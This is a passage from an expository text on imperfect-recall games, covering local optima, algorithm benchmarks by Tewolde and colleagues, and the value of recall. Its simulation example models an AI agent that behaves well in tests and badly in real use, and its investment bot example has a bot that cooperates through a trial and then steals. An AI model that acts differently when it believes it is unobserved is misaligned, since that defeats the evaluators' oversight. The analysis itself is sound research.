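| Liar's dice, four-sided dice | 524,225 | 8 | Too large | 13.7 million | 2 min 31 s | 3 h 19 min |

The information complexity $k$ matters more than the size of the game. Kuhn poker with 12 cards has few histories, but each partner may hold any of the 12 cards, so $k$ is 24 and the graph does not fit in memory. Column generation solves the game in about a second because it works with only a few plans at a time.

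The graph is still impractical for full-size poker. Carminati and colleagues calculate that in Texas hold'em with two teams of two, $k$ is at most 2,652, since each partner can hold 1,326 different pairs of cards. Although $k$ is tiny compared with the number of histories, the bound is exponential in $k$. They also prove, under a common assumption of complexity theory, that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in $k$.

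### Settling for a local optimum

Games that have absentminded players or are too large for the coordinator need another approach. Tewolde and colleagues look for a causal decision theory equilibrium rather than the best strategy, meaning a strategy that can't be improved by changing the action at a single visit to an information set. They compared algorithms on 61 problems with up to 23 million nodes.

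The problems come in three kinds. In the simulation problems, a developer tests an AI agent that cannot tell a test from real use, so both belong to the same information set. In the privacy problems, a program searches a network of people for suitable candidates, such as blood donors, and must forget everyone it finds unsuitable. Tewolde and colleagues compare this to playing Battleship while remembering only the hits. The third kind are randomly generated game trees, included to avoid choosing problems that favor one method.

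A small simulation problem modeled on one of theirs shows what a local optimum is. An agent can act well or badly. In real use, acting well earns it 1 and acting badly earns it 10. Before that, the developer runs a test with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, runs a second test with probability 4/5. If the agent acts badly in a test, it earns 0 and the game ends. An agent that acts well with probability $g$ earns on average

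$$(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g^2)(10 - 9g) = 2 - 0.2g + 4.96g^2 - 5.76g^3.$$

The first factor is the chance that the agent reaches real use, and the second is what it earns there. The best choice is $g \approx 0.55$, which earns about 2.43. Always acting badly ($g = 0$) earns 2, and increasing $g$ slightly from there lowers the payoff, so any method that follows the slope of this curve from a starting point below about 0.02 ends at $g = 0$.

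Regret matching is such a method here. It values each action by the partial derivative of the payoff polynomial with respect to that action's probability. Tewolde and colleagues compared it with projected gradient descent, which takes small steps in the direction that raises the payoff fastest and moves back to the nearest valid probabilities whenever a step produces invalid ones. They also ran Gurobi, a commercial program that searches for the best overall solution and can prove it has found it.

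The table shows results for RM+, the version of regret matching used in CFR+. For RM+ and gradient descent, the values and times are medians over 12 random starting strategies.

| Problem | Gurobi | Projected gradient descent | RM+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 13,000 nodes | 10.38 in 4 min 21 s | 10.38 in 0.7 s | 10.38 in 1.0 s |
| Simulation, 4 million nodes | No strategy in 4 hours | 14.01 in 45 min | 14.01 in 7 min |
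| Privacy, 2.2 million nodes | No strategy in 4 hours | 16.20, did not converge | 16.36 in 3 h 13 min |
| Random, 35,000 nodes | 1.00, did not finish | 0.95 in 3.9 s | 0.92 in 1.2 s |
| Random, 42,000 nodes | 0.69, did not finish | 0.55, did not converge | 0.65 in 5 min 56 s |
| Random, 23 million nodes | No strategy in 4 hours | 0.94 in 3 h 37 min | 0.96 in 23 min |

RM+ converged on 55 of the 61 problems, gradient descent on 44, and Gurobi finished on 17. RM+ also found or tied for the highest value on 43 problems, compared with 27 for gradient descent. AMSGrad, a form of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes, came closest to RM+. It converged on 60 problems but matched the best value on only 37, even though Tewolde and colleagues reported the best of 27 settings for it on each problem, while regret matching has no settings to tune.

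These results do not restore CFR's guarantee, which limits how much a player could have gained with any other strategy in the whole game and depends on counterfactual weights and perfect recall. Following partial derivatives leads at best to a point where no small change helps. On the two smaller random trees in the table, Gurobi found better strategies than RM+ even though its search was unfinished.

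A local optimum can be much worse than the global one. In one example from Tewolde and colleagues, the payoff is $100(x^{100} - 0.01)^2$, where $x$ is the probability of one of two actions. The payoff is about 98 at $x = 1$ and 0.01 at $x = 0$. Below $x \approx 0.955$ it falls as $x$ rises, so regret matching and gradient descent both go to 0 from any starting point there, which happens about 95% of the time with a random start.

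Even a player with perfect recall can get stuck when the values depend on how often play actually reaches a set. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case, which the small tree reproduces with payoffs of 1 for Ll, 0.01 for Rl and 0 for the other two endings. Suppose a player who remembers the first move plans to choose R and then l, but would choose r after L. Changing only the first move to L would earn 0, and changing only the plan for after L has no effect because play never gets there. The player keeps earning 0.01 instead of 1. CFR would still correct the plan for after L, because counterfactual value is computed as if the player had played to reach that set.

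### How much memory is worth

Berker and colleagues define the value of recall as the ratio of a player's payoff with perfect recall to their payoff without it. They compare the game with its coarsest perfect recall refinement, which restores only the information the player forgot.

The agent in the simulation example shows how large the ratio can be. If it could count its tests, it would act well the first two times and badly the third, because a third decision can only be real use. This earns

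$$0.2\cdot 1 + 0.8\,(0.2\cdot 1 + 0.8\cdot 10) = 6.76,$$

about 2.8 times what the agent earns when it forgets. For the absentminded driver, the ratio is 3, since a driver who remembered passing the first intersection would always get home and earn 4 instead of 4/3.

In a game with one player who always uses the best available strategy, memory can raise the payoff only if there is absentmindedness or chance. Without either, a pure strategy can reach the best ending even if the player forgets, as in the forgetting tree, so the ratio is 1.

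Berker and colleagues bound the effect of absentmindedness by asking how often a forgetful player could reach a given ending. The player can choose each action with a probability equal to the fraction of visits on which that action is taken along the path to the ending. To get home, the driver must continue once and exit once, so the driver would exit half the time and succeed with probability 1/4. Getting home is the best ending and is worth 4, so this strategy has an expected payoff of at least 1/4 × 4 = 1. Going to the motel also guarantees 1. Perfect recall can therefore multiply the driver's best expected payoff by at most 4, and the actual factor is 3.

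The bound is exact in a game where the player must choose L for the first half of $n$ rounds and R for the second half, earning 1 if every choice is correct and 0 otherwise. A player who remembers the round always succeeds, but a player who forgets it does best by choosing L or R with equal probability each time, which succeeds with probability $1/2^n$. Memory therefore multiplies the expected payoff by $2^n$.

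Chance can make memory valuable even if no play visits an information set twice. Suppose chance picks one of $n$ symbols, and the player sees it and must name it twice to earn 1. If the player forgets it after the first answer, the second answer is a guess, so memory multiplies the best expected payoff by $n$. If payoffs are never negative and the game has a single chance move, this factor is at most the number of outcomes of that move.

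If a game has both absentmindedness and chance, the two bounds multiply, and the product can be far from the true ratio. For the agent that undergoes tests, the product is 20.25, about seven times the true ratio.

With more than one player, memory can hurt everyone. In an example from Berker and colleagues, Alice is considering an investment bot that starts with a free trial. If the bot cheats in the trial, the game ends and Alice receives a small compensation. If it behaves, it gets her money, which it can then invest for both of them or steal. A bot that cannot tell whether the trial is over does best to behave throughout, because if it tended to cheat, it would probably be caught in the trial. Alice can therefore trust it. A bot that remembers the trial would behave until it had her money and then steal it. Alice expects this and declines to use the bot, so both end up worse off.

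Memory can also add bad local optima. In the tree with Ll = 1 and Rl = 0.01, the forgetful player has only one causal decision theory equilibrium, L-l, which earns 1, but a player who remembers can get stuck in one that earns 0.01. Berker and colleagues avoid this by requiring the strategy to be the limit of strategies that give every action positive probability, so the player must plan sensibly even for positions they do not expect to reach.

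Computing the value of recall is NP-hard even for one player. A designer who can add only a few information sets must decide which existing sets to split so that the player gains the most. Berker and colleagues prove that this problem is also NP-hard, even if the designer can look up the best payoff in every version of the game.
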